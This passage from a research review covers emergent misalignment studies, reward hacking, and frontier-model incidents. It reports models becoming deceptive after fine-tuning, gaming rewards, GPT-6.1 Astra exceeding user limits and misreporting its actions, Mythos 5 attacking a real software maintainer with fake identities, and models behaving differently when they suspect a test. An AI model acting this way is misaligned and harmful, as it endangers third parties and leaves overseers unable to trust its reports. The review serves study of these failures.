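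The study tested eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets, using 3,202 test items that covered eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery. For 12 of the datasets, it also included a control model trained on the same prompts with good answers. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the bad answers caused most of the misalignment, rather than fine-tuning on that subject.

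Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate could do so in very different ways. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code tends to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on incorrect advice leads them to recommend harmful things directly. An average score could therefore stay the same while the models' aims changed. However, Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and experiments with many seeds have shown how much chance can affect what a model learns.

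Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that a model has already learned something like a malicious character from human writing, and fine-tuning strengthens it. Emergent misalignment would then resemble a capability overhang, except that a small change brings out a set of behaviors rather than skills. Other researchers attribute the effects to the intent implied by the training data, or to properties of the training process.

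*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence that a model's earlier dispositions affect its behavior after harmful fine-tuning. The study compared the fine-tuned models' alignment scores on individual questions with those of the original pretrained models, before any training as assistants. The correlation averaged about 0.3 on the larger question sets. This suggests that harmful fine-tuning may partly erase safety training and expose older behavior.

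They also trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. This is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning erases safety training, but it is harder to reconcile with Domingues and colleagues' study, where the controls showed almost no misalignment. The difference could be because those control answers were written or chosen to be aligned, whereas popular forum answers may be blunt or careless about safety.

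### Models that learn to game their rewards

Training on insecure code is artificial, but reward hacking can arise in ordinary reinforcement learning. Domingues and colleagues list reward hacking as a known cause of emergent misalignment. They cite one study in which the hacked tasks were harmless and a November 2025 Anthropic study in which the hacking occurred in the company's production reinforcement learning. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes reward hacking as highly generalizable.

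OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found a milder effect. It examined a version of the reasoning model o3-mini that hacked its rewards and a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the study's main misalignment test. The researchers suspected subtler effects, so they tested for deception on three datasets and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behavior. A feature they associate with a toxic persona was also more active in the fine-tuned GPT-4o model than in a model that had not learned to hack.

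The two companies used different models and training, so their results do not necessarily conflict. OpenAI's result also shows that the conclusion depends heavily on the test, since a developer who looked only for openly malicious answers would have cleared both models.

Reward hacking is more relevant to a capability jump than insecure code is, because the reinforcement learning that makes a model more capable can also teach it to exploit the checker.

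### Aims at successive checkpoints

In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behavior during fine-tuning. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. In its smallest form, the addition to a weight matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, so researchers can easily follow its direction through training.

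In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, training it first on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At every 25th checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. They counted an answer as misaligned if the judge gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. Misalignment rose steeply soon after the risky training began.

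To look for a sudden change inside the model, they measured how sharply the trained addition was turning. If v(t) is its direction at step t, the measure is

cosine of the angle between v(t − 5) − v(t) and v(t + 5) − v(t)

The measure is −1 for a straight path, 0 for a right-angle turn and +1 for a complete reversal. It spiked near step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. Across training, these internal turns did not consistently match the changes in behavior, so a spike would be an unreliable warning of such changes.

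The model also seemed to recover quickly, with 40 examples of safe advice enough to remove most of the misalignment. But this was largely an effect of answer length, because the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and further risky advice could misalign the model again.

Zhang and colleagues measured misalignment against the loss on the fine-tuning data instead of against training steps. In most cases misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. On such a curve, each halving of the loss adds about the same amount of misalignment, and there is no threshold. In some runs the loss dropped quickly and then leveled off, so the same change could be sudden over training steps and gradual over loss. This may explain part of the disagreement about how abrupt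 emergent misalignment is.

Zhang and colleagues also tried several learning-rate schedules, but none produced a model that learned the narrow task equally well with meaningfully less broad misbehavior. They could partly predict which questions the model would answer badly from activations recorded before the harmful fine-tuning, which explained 20–50% of the variation in later alignment scores between questions. These predictions might help a developer choose where to test, but the method has worked only for fine-tuning already known to cause harm.

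None of these studies tracks a model's aims during a sudden gain in general capability. Tree Gridworld tracks both skill and behavior, but only in a single game. The fine-tuning studies track behavior closely while the model learns little that is useful, and none of them compares aims across a series of model sizes. They show that aims can change quickly without a capability jump, but leave open whether such a jump would alter a model's aims.

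### Conduct and capability in frontier models

Comparisons between commercial models cover much larger gains in capability. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It sometimes carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

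The model was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. Greater persistence can increase misconduct even if a model is no more likely to break a rule each time it pushes on. Suppose two models each break a rule 4% of the time when they push past an obstacle. If one gives up at half of all obstacles and the other never gives up, the first would break rules at 2% of obstacles and the second at 4%, so the more useful model would look worse.

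GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, improved on one measure of safety but worsened on another. OpenAI found it much more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. But AISI found that in simulations it carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* identifies those earlier models as GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

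In the most detailed case, a July 2026 test, AISI asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests deliberately allow open internet access and turn off some safety filters. After its first attempts failed, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attack did not succeed.

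In October AISI published a study of why this had happened. It gave Mythos 5 a summary of its actions, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When asked, the model often agreed that the attack would be harmful, but when allowed to continue, it attacked. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that AISI repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. The model justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated, and it never made the opposite mistake.

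AISI calls this motivated reasoning and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Claude models. That counts against Millidge's view that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because the model could judge the action correctly but took it anyway. However, AISI also found that newer Claude models attacked less, so progress did not inevitably make conduct worse.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started after a series of failed attempts, so these percentages do not estimate how often a model would attack in an ordinary task.

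Other comparisons are also mixed. AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage at roughly twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not appear to have this problem. In the cheating study, the rate of attempts showed no clear trend with capability. AISI concluded that the details of training, including alignment training, substantially shape this behavior. It also warned that cheating could do more damage as models improve, even if it doesn't become more common, because more capable models may find methods that are harder to detect.

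### Why model comparisons can mislead

When companies train a more capable model, they also change the data, the rewards and the safety training. If GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped more than its predecessor, the cause may have been greater capability or a reward for finishing tasks. Likewise, newer Claude models may have attacked less because Anthropic trained them differently. Separating these causes would require models that differ in capability but have had the same alignment training, or models of equal capability that have had different alignment training.

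Models may also notice that they are in a test. The newer Claude models that attacked less also said more often that they were being tested. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share s of runs, attacks at rate a in those runs and attacks at rate b in the others. Testers then observe an attack rate of

s × a + (1 − s) × b

With a = 2% and b = 20%, raising s from 10% to 80% cuts the observed rate from 18.2% to 5.6%, even though the model behaves the same as before when it believes the situation is real. Suspecting a test could also make a model's conduct look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Mythos 5, for example, used the belief that its target was simulated as a reason to attack.

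The table sets out what each of the main studies varied and how fast the change came.

| Study | What changed | What stayed fixed | How abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langosco and colleagues, CoinRun | Position of the coin | Weights, skills and reward rule | At once, when the coin moved |
| Shah and colleagues, Tree Gridworld | Chopping skill, then the forest, then the agent's restraint | Reward rule | Over training, with a long delay before restraint |
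| Domingues and colleagues | Behavior outside the training subject | Training recipe, and prompts shared with the controls | Unknown, since they compared models before and after |
| Rao and colleagues | Misaligned answers to harmless questions | Original weights, with only an addition trained | Steep rise soon after risky training began |
| Zhang and colleagues | Alignment scores on unrelated questions | Type of fine-tuning | Mostly gradual as loss fell |
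| *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* | Reward hacking and a toxic-persona feature | 0% score on the main misalignment test | Unknown, since it compares separate models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, as reported by Digital Trends | Skill at complex tasks rose and respect for limits fell | Unknown | Between one model and the next |
| Anthropic's replays, as reported by Kumari | The model, including its capability and training | Transcript up to the replay point | 83% for Mythos 5 against 0–13% for three others |
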